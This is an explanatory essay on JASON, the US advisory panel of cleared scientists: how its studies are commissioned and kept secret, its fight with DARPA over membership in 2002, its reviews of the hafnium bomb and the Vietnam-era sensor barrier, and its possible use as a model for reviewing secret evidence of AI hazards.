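# JASON, the US panel of cleared academic scientists, as a model for reviewing secret hazards

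## What JASON is and how one of its studies is made

JASON is an independent group of scientists, mostly university professors, who hold security clearances and advise the US government on technical questions, many of them secret. It began work in 1960. Its members, the Jasons, gather each summer to answer questions from government agencies. The agency that asks for a study, called the sponsor, pays for it and owns the report. Subjects have ranged from missile defence and nuclear test bans to beached whales and the privacy of census data. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, took the name from the Greek myth, and it is not an acronym.

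The Jasons see their role as checking science that nobody else can check. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) gives their reasoning that classified work can drift away from what is physically possible, because it is done by small, isolated groups of government scientists and cannot go out for peer review. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous can be similarly hard to check when a company or a government keeps it from the public. How far JASON could serve as a model for reviewing such evidence depends on its contracts, its clearances and its rules about who may read what.

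### Founding and hosts

In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started Project 137, a summer programme in which scientists worked on military problems. Wheeler wanted to follow it with a permanent, full-time organisation. Few physicists were keen, according to *The Jasons* (Panofsky, 2006), a review of Finkbeiner's book on JASON by a physicist who had been a member since 1965. Three participants in Project 137, Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, preferred an arrangement that let professors do defence work while keeping their university posts. They met at Los Alamos in December 1959 with Marvin Stern and Charles Townes of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body. JASON started the next month with about 20 physicists, most of them theorists.

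Because JASON's work is part-time, members who annoy a sponsor risk some summer income but not their careers. The part-time design also means that the group owns very little and needs another organization to hold the government contract, book flights and guard documents. The Institute for Defense Analyses did this first, with money from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). SRI, a research institute in California, took over in the early 1970s and was later replaced by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), research bodies that work mainly for the government. The JASON contract brought in about $6 million of MITRE's $1.5 billion in revenue in fiscal 2017, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on nuclear affairs.

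The host's duties are extensive but clerical. In May 2026 the Pentagon invited research centres to express interest in the next hosting contract. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a commercial copy of the Pentagon's notice, lists the duties as arranging travel, hosting at least four meetings a year, preparing study proposals, coordinating the final reports, and supplying classified offices and computers. The list does not include choosing members, which JASON does itself.

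Finkbeiner put the membership at 30 to 40 in 2011, while the 2026 notice gives about 70. Aftergood (2006), in *The Secret History of the JASONs*, noted that the 36 Jasons she interviewed for her earlier book were roughly half the membership, which also points to about 70. The lower figure probably leaves out the senior advisers, who can stay with the group as long as they like.

### Clearance and need to know

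A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level. Investigators look into a person's history, and an agency decides whether he or she can keep secrets. President Barack Obama set out the general rules in Executive Order 13526 of 2009, with three levels of classification (confidential, secret and top secret) that rise with the damage a leak would do. All Jasons held top-secret clearances when Finkbeiner described the group in 2011.

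Under the same order, a reader with a clearance must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means that somebody in the executive branch has decided that the reader needs this particular information for a government task. The most sensitive material has further restrictions. Information about intelligence sources and methods is usually kept in compartments (sensitive compartmented information, or SCI), and some military projects are special access programmes, each with its own list of approved readers. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), a summary of the same Pentagon notice, shows that Jasons can see both types of material. The host must manage clearances up to those levels and maintain a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room or building that meets government standards for handling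 such documents.

A cleared reviewer sees only what the holder of a secret agrees to show. For JASON, the holder is very often the sponsor, the agency whose programme is under review. A sponsor who wants a usable answer has good reason to share information freely. Jasons can ask for more, but they can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

Experience is a partial remedy. When the biochemist Gerald Joyce was about to become JASON's head in 2011, he had been a member for 14 years, which was below the median. He told Finkbeiner that it took about that long to learn "who's on the chess board and how things are done". Someone who has studied a weapons programme over ten summers has a fair idea of which test data ought to exist. A newly formed panel would lack that knowledge, however high its clearances.

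All of this concerns state secrets, and a clearance has no bearing on company secrets. The executive order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. A firm's unpublished test results, source code and customer records are ordinarily its own property, protected by trade-secret law and private contracts. An outsider can see them if the firm agrees, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, or if a law or a court compels the firm to hand them over, but JASON itself has no power to compel anyone.

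The boundary between state secrets and company secrets has exceptions. A company doing classified work for the government holds state secrets, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons even when a private party produces the data. But an AI developer's ordinary safety records are company secrets, so top-secret clearances would give a panel no right to read them.

### From question to report

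A JASON study begins when an agency has a question and pays for the answer through an umbrella contract between the Pentagon and the host, formally called an indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity contract. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, quoted an official's explanation of the arrangement in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019). All work is done under task orders, "essentially mini-contracts", which agencies place on the umbrella contract. Each study has its own task order, and any government agency can open one, even if the agency has nothing to do with defence.

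The JASON contract that MITRE won in March 2021 had a ceiling of $46,980,753 and committed no money at signing, according to the Pentagon announcement in Defense Daily. By mid-2026 the government had committed about $52.3 million, by HigherGov's count, or roughly $10 million a year for the studies and the host's services together. That exceeds the original ceiling, which the Pentagon decided to raise in March 2026, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). In the same month it placed a one-year order with MITRE for programme support, worth up to $7.0 million. The umbrella contract was due to expire late that summer. Only FFRDCs and their university equivalents may compete for the next one, because the Pentagon wants a host without commercial interests in the results.

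Without the umbrella contract, a small agency with a single question would have to negotiate its own contract, find cleared scientists and rent secure rooms, and most would not bother. The Pentagon dropped this arrangement in 2019 and offered a contract for a single study instead, which would have shut out the other agencies. Congress wanted the old structure back. In its *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019), on that year's defence bill, House and Senate negotiators asked for one agreement that could cover many studies and that other federal agencies could use.

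An agency must agree on the question with JASON before commissioning a study. According to Finkbeiner, the question must be well defined, specific, answerable and useful. The answer has to be technical, argued from equations and scientific first principles, and JASON stays away from policy. Agencies sometimes asked for studies of insurgents and terrorists, but Joyce planned to tell regular sponsors that the group did not think it could usefully do social science. He also planned to list keywords for each member's expertise and ask sponsors which ones they needed most. In 2011 JASON had between five and ten sponsors and more requests than it could accept. About 60% of its questions came from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies, and the rest came from a changing set of other sponsors. In December 2019, FAS reported that the year's studies included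 one on the ageing of plutonium warhead cores for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), one on biological threats for the Department of Energy and one on the security of basic research for the National Science Foundation.

Because JASON answers only the question it is paid to answer, it can be right about that question and silent about a worse problem next to it. But a narrow answer to a well-chosen question can settle a matter that a broad review would leave open. Finkbeiner gives the example of an Army plan for a rail gun, which fires projectiles along metal rails using an electric current. The Jasons found that such a gun could outrange ordinary artillery but that nobody could make it small enough to fit on a tank, and the Pentagon's research office ended the programme.

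The work follows the academic calendar. In spring, the sponsor's staff brief the Jasons on the problem and its classified background. In summer, the group moves for up to six weeks into a secure building in La Jolla, San Diego, where members read, calculate, argue, write and occasionally do an experiment. Other Jasons then criticise the draft, and the final report goes to the sponsor by 1 October, the first day of the government's financial year. An agency that briefs the group in April can therefore have its answer within six months. The National Academy of Sciences, which also selects its own members, can take years over a report and prefers unclassified subjects.

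Criticism by colleagues is the closest a secret report gets to peer review. Its strengths are that the critics hold the necessary clearances and have no part in the programme under study. But they are also the writers' friends, belong to the same small group and have heard the same briefings from the same sponsor, so they will not know about anything the sponsor left out in the spring.

The method also depends on members attending. They told Finkbeiner that much of JASON's value comes from long arguments face to face, and that attendance had become the group's biggest challenge. Some came for four days a week, some skipped a summer and some came only for certain studies. Pay does not explain why they come. The daily rate was $850 in 2004, or about $25,500 for six full working weeks, and Finkbeiner put the going rate for industrial consulting at ten times as much. Members cited the country's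 security and the pleasure of working on unfamiliar problems with people they admired. They had to weigh these reasons against the toll on their own research and their families.

### Who owns the answer

The finished report belongs to the sponsor. JASON does not publish it and cannot make the sponsor act on it. The group also keeps no formal record of what happens to its advice. Finkbeiner found that most reports disappear into classified programmes or routine government decision-making.

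She put the classified share at between half and three-quarters. FAS's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, an online archive of released reports, puts the unclassified share at about half, which is consistent with the low end of her range. Neither figure measures how much the public can read, because a sponsor can also withhold an unclassified report. FAS allowed for this in December 2020 when it described the majority of JASON's output as classified "or otherwise restricted".

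In 2016 JASON wrote a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) entitled *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*. Aftergood requested a copy in August 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request government records. Seven months later USDA (2019) replied that it had found the 133-page report and would release none of it. The department relied on the exemption for an agency's internal deliberations, which protects opinions and recommendations that officials receive before they settle on a policy, and did not invoke national security. It wrote that disclosure could inhibit frank exchange within the agency and confuse the public about its policy positions.

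That reasoning fits a JASON report badly. The group confines itself to technical questions and declines to advise on policy, yet about three years after the study the department withheld every page as part of a policy deliberation. Some of those pages presumably described how satellites, sensors or statistics can estimate a harvest, which is technical information rather than confidential opinion. Aftergood appealed. FAS reported that in spring 2019 DARPA rejected his appeal over another unclassified JASON report from 2016, *Counterspace*, saying it was deliberative and contained information subject to arms export controls. Sponsors sometimes release part of a document, as the NNSA did with a redacted summary of work on plutonium.

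There is a serious argument for letting sponsors keep this control. An official who orders an outside review of his or her own programme takes a risk. A bad verdict, if made public, will reach the programme's rivals, the press and the congressional committee that sets its budget. Faced with that, most officials would ask for a gentle review or none. It is much safer to request a review and give the reviewers embarrassing test data when only the official receives the verdict.

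Finkbeiner's interviews support this up to a point, since sponsors told her that they went to JASON only when they really wanted the answer. In one hypothetical case, an agency director has a technology that does not work. The agency's own advisory board is reluctant to kill the project and recommends further research. The director suspects the board of being polite and goes to JASON. One sponsor said that giving JASON an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion".

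This evidence is thin. Sponsors were describing their own motives, and they used invented examples because they would not discuss real ones. It also shows only that the officials who come to JASON want to hear bad news. Officials who would rather not know never place a task order, and FAS judged in 2020 that demand for evaluations of this sort was limited. Sponsors also don't have to act on the bad news they receive. An official can read that a programme will fail, keep the report secret and continue the programme, and the Jasons who wrote the report are not allowed to tell anyone what it contains.

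Congress funds the programmes that JASON reviews, and in May 2019 a bipartisan group of senators and representatives wrote that members of Congress had long relied on JASON's advice about nuclear weapons, space and emerging technologies. Yet the reports go first to the agencies that Congress is supposed to oversee. Legislators can get around this by ordering a study themselves. The defence bill for fiscal 2020 called for JASON assessments of electronic warfare programmes and of ways to replace the W78 warhead, and Finkbeiner mentions nuclear programmes that could not get new money until JASON had reviewed them. Ordering a study helps when Congress already suspects a problem, but is less useful when the first sign of trouble is in a report that no legislator knows about.

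The public loses even more, because an outsider usually cannot tell whether a study exists. Other scientists cannot check a withheld report for mistakes. An agency can also benefit from JASON's reputation for candour by releasing the reports it likes while withholding the others.

### Legal status

JASON is hardly an institution in law, since it has no charter from Congress and no powers of its own. In the crop letter, the Department of Agriculture described it as a group of "private sector individuals" under contract to give advice. The 2019 conference report treats it as an existing outside group with which the Pentagon should make an arrangement.

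The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most panels of outsiders that advise the US government. A committee under the Act must file a charter before it meets and keep detailed minutes, and the public may inspect its documents. A federal official has to chair or attend every meeting. The sponsoring agency must aim for a fairly balanced membership, and the committee normally expires after two years unless somebody renews it. The Act lets agencies close meetings on classified subjects, so secrecy alone would not exempt JASON.

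The Act covers groups that an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice, and the courts read both words narrowly. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid a consulting firm to assemble a panel on the cancer risks of benzene. The agency set the questions, suggested 24 possible members and could veto the firm's choices. Daniel Byrd, a toxicologist who had tried and failed to get the panel's notes before it met, sued and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington. *Daniel M. Byrd, III v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson 1999) holds that an agency establishes a panel only if it forms the panel itself, and here the firm had picked the members. An agency utilises a panel only if it manages or controls it, and even significant influence is not enough. The agency's written assignment defining the work, the equivalent of a JASON task order, made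 no difference.

JASON looks further from government control than the benzene panel did, since no agency supplies a list of candidates or has a veto. The current federal rules also suggest that JASON is exempt, because eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) excludes committees that non-federal bodies created and that the executive branch does not actually manage or control. Neither the court nor the rules mention JASON, so its exemption is a fairly safe inference.

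The best counter-argument is that JASON's host, MITRE, may bring the panel under an older precedent. Henderson noted that this precedent also covers panels managed by a "semiprivate" body that the government helped to create, but she set it aside because the benzene consultants were not such a body. MITRE, which began in 1958 as an engineering organisation for the Air Force, is a more plausible candidate. A litigant would still have to show that MITRE manages the panel's deliberations as well as its travel and safes, and the current rules define "utilized" only in terms of control by federal officials and agencies.

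JASON counts as outside the government under one law and inside it under another. As a private group, it does not have to publish minutes or a charter, or open its files to the public. But the FOIA exemption that the Department of Agriculture used covers only documents passed within or between agencies. The department could use it because an agency may treat a report it ordered from outside consultants as an internal document.

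Applying the advisory committee law in full would fix some of these problems, but it would probably destroy what sponsors value, since an agency would then have to shape the membership and send an official to every meeting. JASON is now free to choose its members and reach its own conclusions. But it depends on a contract, which is why the Pentagon could nearly end it in 2019 just by declining to sign another.

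## How members are chosen, and the 2002 dispute with DARPA

JASON's managers are members themselves, and no agency appoints them. They invite new members and can ask existing ones to leave, and sponsors have no say in either decision. In late 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had been JASON's main sponsor for four decades, demanded a say in choosing members. JASON refused, DARPA ended its contract, and the group nearly shut down before a more senior Pentagon office began sponsoring it in May 2002.

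### Who gets in

The founders listed people they wanted to work with and invited them to a presentation in Washington. About 80% joined. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), all of them were high-level physicists and friends of the founders, and seven later won Nobel Prizes. Personal ties could still bring people in after that. Richard Blankenbecler, who attended his first summer study in 1962, recalled that his membership grew out of university work with Marvin Goldberger, one of the founders (Aaserud, *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler*, 1987).

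By 2002 JASON had fixed criteria for membership. *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002) lists them as significant research accomplishments, a tenured post at a research university and a willingness to commit to a long session every summer. The tenure rule allows some flexibility, since Richard Garwin of IBM took part in a JASON review in 1999. But it normally excludes company engineers and executives, so today it would exclude most of the people who build the leading AI models.

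Candidates also have to be able to get a security clearance, as Roy Schwitters, a Texas physicist who later headed the group, told the magazine Physics Today in 2002. This gives the government some influence over membership, because an agency can keep a candidate out by refusing the clearance, though it can't use this power to appoint members.

Only 23 people joined JASON from 2010 to 2019, or two to three a year. Members can stay for decades, although in 2002 they were expected to become senior advisers, a less active role, at 65. Because turnover is so low, JASON's make-up has changed slowly. It began to add scientists other than physicists in the early 1970s, only after DARPA had branched out into materials and computing, and "after some acrimony", as Finkbeiner puts it. By the end of the 1980s it had computer scientists, mathematicians, engineers and oceanographers. Biologists followed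 in the 1990s, and JASON ran training sessions at which physicists learned to sequence DNA. In 2002 nearly 40% of members had doctorates in fields other than physics, and by 2011 about half the members were not physicists.

The first woman joined JASON 23 years after it was founded. Women made up about 10% of the members in 2002 and, by Finkbeiner's count, still 10% in 2011. However, nine of the 23 people who joined from 2010 to 2019 were women.

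### DARPA's three candidates

Late in 2001 DARPA, under its director, Tony Tether, insisted that JASON admit three people. Two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an internet-related company and one from a computer firm, and the third was a Washington-area engineer. The Jasons discussed the demand several times, decided the candidates fell short of the group's standards, and turned them down. DARPA then cancelled the contract. "It was take it or leave," Schwitters said in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002).

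The cancelled contract was worth $1.5 million a year. JASON had 40 to 50 members and an annual budget of about $3.5 million, so DARPA supplied nearly half of its money. DARPA also controlled much of the rest, because other agencies paid for their studies through its contract. The Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies had no dispute with JASON, but they were about to lose its services too.

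DARPA's public explanation was that JASON had not kept up with the times. Jan Walker, a spokeswoman, told Puzzanghera that the Jasons had been very valuable during the Cold War, on subjects such as submarine detection, but had stayed focused on physics while defence technology moved towards computing. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist and a Jason, answered that members had doctorates in computer science, biology and chemical engineering, and that the group had written ten reports on biological questions between 1997 and 2001.

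This was a good reply to the charge that JASON was a club of ageing Cold Warriors, but ten biology reports don't address the complaint about computing. Two Silicon Valley executives were also a plausible choice for an agency that wanted more expertise in information technology.

Several Jasons believed that DARPA really wanted some control over the group's agenda. Congressional staff told Physics Today that people on Capitol Hill widely saw the demand as politically motivated, and Puzzanghera pointed out that JASON's findings on missile defence and nuclear testing were awkward for the Bush administration. Neither article gives direct evidence that those findings prompted the demand. Tether would not discuss the dispute and the Jasons would not name the three candidates, so an outsider can't tell whether the candidates were unqualified favourites of the director or capable engineers whom JASON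 rejected because of where they worked.

JASON could not give way, because if it had accepted three members to keep its contract with DARPA, the agency's next director could have asked for three more.

On 26 March 2002, Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to the leaders of the House committees on defence policy and defence spending. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reprints the letter. Holt argued that letting the Pentagon choose members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice", and warned that JASON needed a decision by 1 April to hold its spring meeting as planned. John Marburger, who directed the White House science office, also supported JASON, saying publicly that the government would always want a group like it available.

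Meanwhile, the defence secretary's office sent a note to the research and engineering office, which sits directly above DARPA, asking it to see "if it makes sense to retain them". That office decided that it did. On 10 May it signed a $3.3 million contract to run until the end of the year, with MITRE still as host, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). Steven Koonin, the Caltech physicist who chaired JASON, said about 15 studies were waiting. The summer session could go ahead in mid-June, although the dispute had already delayed some projects, including work on counterterrorism.

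JASON kept its rule on choosing members, but it survived only because it had admirers in Congress and the White House and because other agencies still wanted its studies. The office that rescued it in 2002 dropped it in 2019.

### The hafnium review

JASON reviewed a proposed weapon, the hafnium bomb, in 1999 and found the idea hopeless. After JASON's break with DARPA in 2002, DARPA spent millions of dollars on it.

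The idea depended on a nuclear isomer, an atomic nucleus that holds extra energy and normally releases it slowly as gamma rays. DARPA estimated that one isomer of hafnium stores about 10,000 times as much energy per gram as TNT. This isomer takes 31 years to lose half of its stored energy, but a weapon would have to release it all at once. In 1998 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, pointed a second-hand dental X-ray machine at a speck of this hafnium. His team reported that gamma rays at two energies became a few per cent more frequent, which suggested that X-rays could trigger the release.

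Most nuclear physicists did not believe the result. The excess was less than three standard deviations above the background, and it implied that the nuclei absorbed X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allowed, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). But some officials in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies took the result seriously and worried that Russia was ahead.

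Peter Zimmerman, then chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the bomb was impossible. But he remembered that in 1939 a US admiral had brushed off Enrico Fermi's request for Navy funding for fission research, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Zimmerman describes taking the problem to JASON. He asked whether Collins had really shown faster decay, whether the proposed mechanism fitted known physics, and whether anyone was likely to produce enough of the isomer, or a way to set it off, within 20 years. The study cost him $20,000, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

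Koonin led the review, and Garwin, the physicists Sidney Drell and William Happer, and others took part. They read the paper, heard from two of its authors and judged the experiment "inconclusive, at best". They also found that a bomb would fail even if the triggering worked. The gamma rays would spread through the hafnium so quickly that it would fly apart before releasing much of its energy. They recommended settling the question of triggering with a proper experiment at a synchrotron, which produces far more intense X-rays.

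*Scary Things Come in Small Packages* (Weinberger 2004) reports that the review lasted one day and that Collins never spoke to the group. Collins later compared such expert panels to the people who burned Giordano Bruno. Eminent physicists had dismissed an outsider's work in a day, which is roughly what critics of a self-selecting panel would fear.

The Jasons were right, however, and had proposed a test that could have proved them wrong. Scientists from three national laboratories ran it at Argonne in 2001, with X-rays around 100,000 times as intense as those from the dental machine, and saw no effect. When Collins objected that their target had blocked the relevant X-rays, they changed the target, repeated the experiment in 2002, and again saw no effect. That year the Institute for Defense Analyses, after reviewing hundreds of papers for the Pentagon, concluded that Collins's original article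 should not have passed peer review.

DARPA went ahead anyway. It awarded contracts worth about $7 million, most of them to institutions linked to the 1998 experiment, and planned to spend $30 million over 2004 and 2005. It also appointed a 12-member panel to work out how to produce the isomer in quantity. One member, the Stanford accelerator physicist William Herrmannsfeldt, searched the web for "hafnium" and found the Argonne experiment, which led him to the JASON review. He begged the panel's chairman, Ehsan Khan, to invite someone from the Argonne team. Herrmannsfeldt said Khan refused because it would be "too disruptive".

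DARPA had chosen the panel's members, question and speakers, but five of the members still signed a letter in August 2003 calling for an independent review of the evidence for triggering. Koonin and Drell were among the outside experts who supported them. The letter did not lead to such a review.

DARPA argued in its defence that a foreign adversary might develop the technology first. That was a reasonable argument for checking the claim, but Weinberger (2008), in *Scary Things That Don't Exist*, points out that DARPA never paid an independent group to repeat the 1998 experiment. It funded only experimenters who had worked on the original. Planning for production before anyone had confirmed the effect made even less sense.

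In 2004, the House and Senate armed services committees rejected the $4.0 million that DARPA had requested for the next year. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* quotes their reports. The House committee cited the failure of "distinguished scientists" to replicate the experiment and directed the defence secretary to end the programme. Zimmerman gives much of the credit to Weinberger's cover article in the Washington Post's Sunday magazine. JASON's verdict thus took five years to prevail, with help from two experiments, a rebellious panel member and a journalist. The people involved could all discuss the physics openly, and Herrmannsfeldt came across the review through a web search, which would have been impossible if it had been secret.

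The evidence is too weak to treat DARPA's break with JASON as a punishment for the hafnium review. Weinberger connects the two only by timing. She writes that JASON's move out of DARPA was fortunate for Martin Stickley, the manager who promoted the hafnium programme after he arrived in 2002. By then DARPA had already demanded three new members. Zimmerman puts the start of DARPA's big isomer programmes in 2001, which would bring the events closer together, but he does not connect them.

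### Should a panel choose its own members?

The main argument for self-selection is that a sponsor cannot pack the panel. In December 2020 FAS contrasted JASON with the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on management and whose members are appointed by officials. The Trump administration had just replaced members of that board, and FAS described such appointees as "political allies or persons of dubious qualifications". When DARPA tried to add three people to JASON, a group of 40 or 50, the group refused, and DARPA's only remaining option was to end its sponsorship entirely. That was much more drastic than replacing a few members of an appointed board, and it angered other agencies and drew in Congress.

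Officials can also abolish an appointed board by reorganising it. The Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon since 1956. The defence secretary appointed its members for terms of one to four years and had to renew the appointments annually. In January 2026 the Pentagon merged it with the Defense Innovation Board to form a new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, saying it wanted to eliminate overlapping groups that delayed results. The two boards may well have overlapped somewhat, but the merger also shows that an official who dislikes a board's advice has lawful and undramatic ways to change the board.

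The government has also dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since President Trump took office, as reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026). In September 2026 the Pentagon announced a Homeland Defense Board chaired by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to *Hegseth to chair Pentagon's new Homeland Defense advisory board* (Seck, 2026). Such a board may be useful for coordinating policy, but it is poorly suited to telling the secretary that one of his programmes does not work.

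Self-selection protects JASON only against interference with its membership. Sponsors still choose the questions, control most of the evidence, and can end their sponsorship.

It also has drawbacks. People tend to recruit people they know and respect, and they usually respect work like their own. Zimmerman, an admirer, calls JASON a self-perpetuating "club". Merit alone does not easily explain the 23 years without a woman, even though physics was then a heavily male field. No outside authority could have made JASON recruit more widely, whereas the law at least requires agencies to seek a fair balance on most committees they appoint.

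The effect on JASON's judgement is harder to determine. Physicists are well equipped to show that a bomb can't work, as in the hafnium case, but less well equipped to foresee how people or organisations will behave. Members may also share political instincts. Steve Lukasik, a former director of DARPA, told Gizmodo in 2015 that the Jasons were "peaceniks". Critics of nuclear weapons have complained of the opposite. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship*, written in response to a JASON study of the nuclear weapons laboratories, argues that the group is often wrong, and especially vulnerable when a sponsor's questions allow only the answer "yes". Both complaints could be true, since a group can lean one way on war and another on the laboratories' budgets, but neither is evidence that JASON's members settle technical questions by their politics.

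Secrecy about membership is a more serious problem. In 2002 there was no comprehensive public list of Jasons, and professors rarely put the job on their résumés. In 2019, according to POGO, only the chair and vice-chair acknowledged their membership. The Air Force, by contrast, publicly named 14 appointees to its own science board in July 2026 (Smith 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*), so anyone can look up their employers and publications.

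JASON's chair in 2019, Russell Hemley, called it "a completely independent body" that owed nothing to the armed services or defence contractors. That may be true of the group, but individual professors can still have research grants from an agency whose programme they review, or consult for a company that would profit from it. The Pentagon's demand for a disinterested host does not prevent such conflicts, because the host does not write the conclusions. A sponsor may know who worked on its study and can ask about their interests, but the public and rival scientists whose work the panel has rejected cannot do so without the names.

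JASON could fix much of this without giving up its right to choose its own members. It could publish its membership and members' financial interests but keep the subjects of its secret studies confidential. Some members might leave, and foreign intelligence services could more easily identify people with top-secret clearances, but the Air Force evidently accepts the risk of naming its advisers.

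## Two studies on the Vietnam War, 1966 and 1967

JASON lost much of its anonymity in 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of US decisions on Vietnam. The papers described how, in the summer of 1966, a group of Jasons had designed a barrier of mines and hidden sensors to keep North Vietnamese troops and supplies out of South Vietnam. Four other Jasons studied whether the United States should use nuclear weapons in the war. They concluded that using them would carry great risks and achieve little. The Pentagon kept their report secret until 2002.

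JASON had more say over its subjects then than it has now. In *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman recalled that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for each summer's work as a block, and that members picked their topics after hearing briefings. Deitchman was on the staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which then hosted JASON, and had just spent two years at the Pentagon managing research for the war. By his account, the Jasons were troubled by the seemingly endless bombing of North Vietnam and hoped to help the United States find a way out of it. With help from George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, they asked the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, whether he would welcome a study, and he agreed.

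### The sensor barrier

Some of the group assessed the bombing and concluded it had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. Deitchman added a short paper arguing that the United States could not win by attrition, because the other side started most of the fighting and could keep its losses in line with its recruitment. John McNaughton, the assistant defence secretary who heard the results first, was unhappy. Deitchman remembered him treating the poor data on enemy losses as a failure of the study rather than a reason to rethink the strategy.

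The barrier was meant to give McNamara an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. The North moved men and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through Laos. If the United States could close the trail, it would have less reason to bomb the North.

*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) proposed a barrier with two zones. One, about 100 by 20 kilometres, would stop people on foot and would run along the southern edge of the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams and into Laos. The other, about 100 by 40 kilometres, would cover the truck roads in Laos.

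In the foot zone, aircraft would scatter small "Gravel" mines over the unused valleys so that troops could not open new paths. JASON assumed that soldiers could clear mines from the trails already in use, so for those trails it relied mainly on listening devices adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys. These would hang in the treetops by their parachutes and transmit by radio when they picked up a noise. They could detect a truck at about 2,000 feet but not a man walking, so aircraft might also drop aspirin-sized charges that would bang harmlessly underfoot. Patrol aircraft would monitor the signals day and night and guide attack aircraft, armed with cluster bombs, to the source. The aim was to kill about 30% of the moving targets, on the assumption that North Vietnam would not go on accepting such losses.

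JASON estimated that each month the barrier would use 20 million Gravel mines, 10,000 cluster bombs, 1,600 sensors and possibly 25 million of the tiny charges. It would also need 68 patrol aircraft. JASON put the running cost at about $800 million a year, excluding existing aircraft and factories and any planes the enemy shot down.

The JASON scientists acknowledged gaps in their knowledge. Generals, intelligence officers and the US ambassador to Laos had given them conflicting accounts of basic matters, such as whether trucks drove with their lights on and whether troops rode in them. The scientists expected North Vietnam to find countermeasures, perhaps within months, by sweeping mines, fooling the sensors or luring aircraft into ambushes, so they considered the first version of the barrier worth installing only if better ones followed. North Vietnam could also send supplies by sea or through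 Cambodia. The United States might not know for a long time whether the barrier worked, because the roughly 100,000 enemy troops in the South had stockpiles to live on and, with 5,000 arriving each month, replacing the whole force took 20 months. Deitchman recalled telling McNamara that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success.

The study gave much less attention to the people who lived there. It called the foot zone virtually unpopulated, but elsewhere it put the region's population at up to about 20 people per square mile. At that density, about 15,000 people would have lived in the zone.

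### What McNamara built

McNamara liked the idea anyway. When the scientists came to brief him around the beginning of September, he told them he had already read the report, opened it at pages he had marked and asked questions, mostly about the barrier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, he later described a system costing about $1 billion, with fences, artillery and mobile troops in the east and air-dropped mines and sensors in the west, mainly in Laos. On 15 September, the magazine reports, he put a general in charge of the project without waiting for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the study.

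JASON had little influence on the eastern half of the barrier. McNamara originally intended to build a manned barrier along the demilitarized zone, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history. Deitchman and colleagues thought a fence along the border much less desirable because of the rough terrain, the risk of ambush and the extra US casualties. They allowed only for a short manned section near the coast, if it proved necessary. But in 1967 US Marines bulldozed a strip 600 metres wide and 11 kilometres long between fortified bases. By November the ground line required 7,578 Marines, while the air-supported part used 4,080 Americans. North Vietnamese forces attacked the western end early in 1968, and construction stopped that October.

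The system in Laos, known as Igloo White, began operating in late 1967 and came closer to the design. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes how aircraft dropped sensors along the trail and other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, which interpreted them and passed targets to commanders, who sent attack aircraft. The system could track trucks, but its counterpart for foot trails never went into service as planned. Deitchman recalled that the counterpart's equipment went instead to the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh, where an artillery officer who had visited the Jasons in Santa Barbara used the sensors to find North Vietnamese positions.

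Officials had estimated that the whole barrier would cost $1.5 billion to build and $740 million a year to run. In 1969 Melvin Laird, by then defense secretary, told Congress that the barrier had failed to meet its goals despite its high cost. The Pentagon's official history later reached no conclusion on how much the barrier had reduced infiltration, but it criticised McNamara for forcing an idea from civilian academics on a reluctant military and ignoring informed objections.

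The barrier failed as a substitute for bombing. President Lyndon Johnson did not end the bombing of the North until November 1968, and Igloo White gave American aircraft more targets in Laos. In their report, the Jasons had expected the barrier to be added to existing attacks on the supply routes rather than to replace them, which made this outcome fairly likely. They wanted less bombing, but they had given McNamara a new way to bomb and had no means of making him give up the old one.

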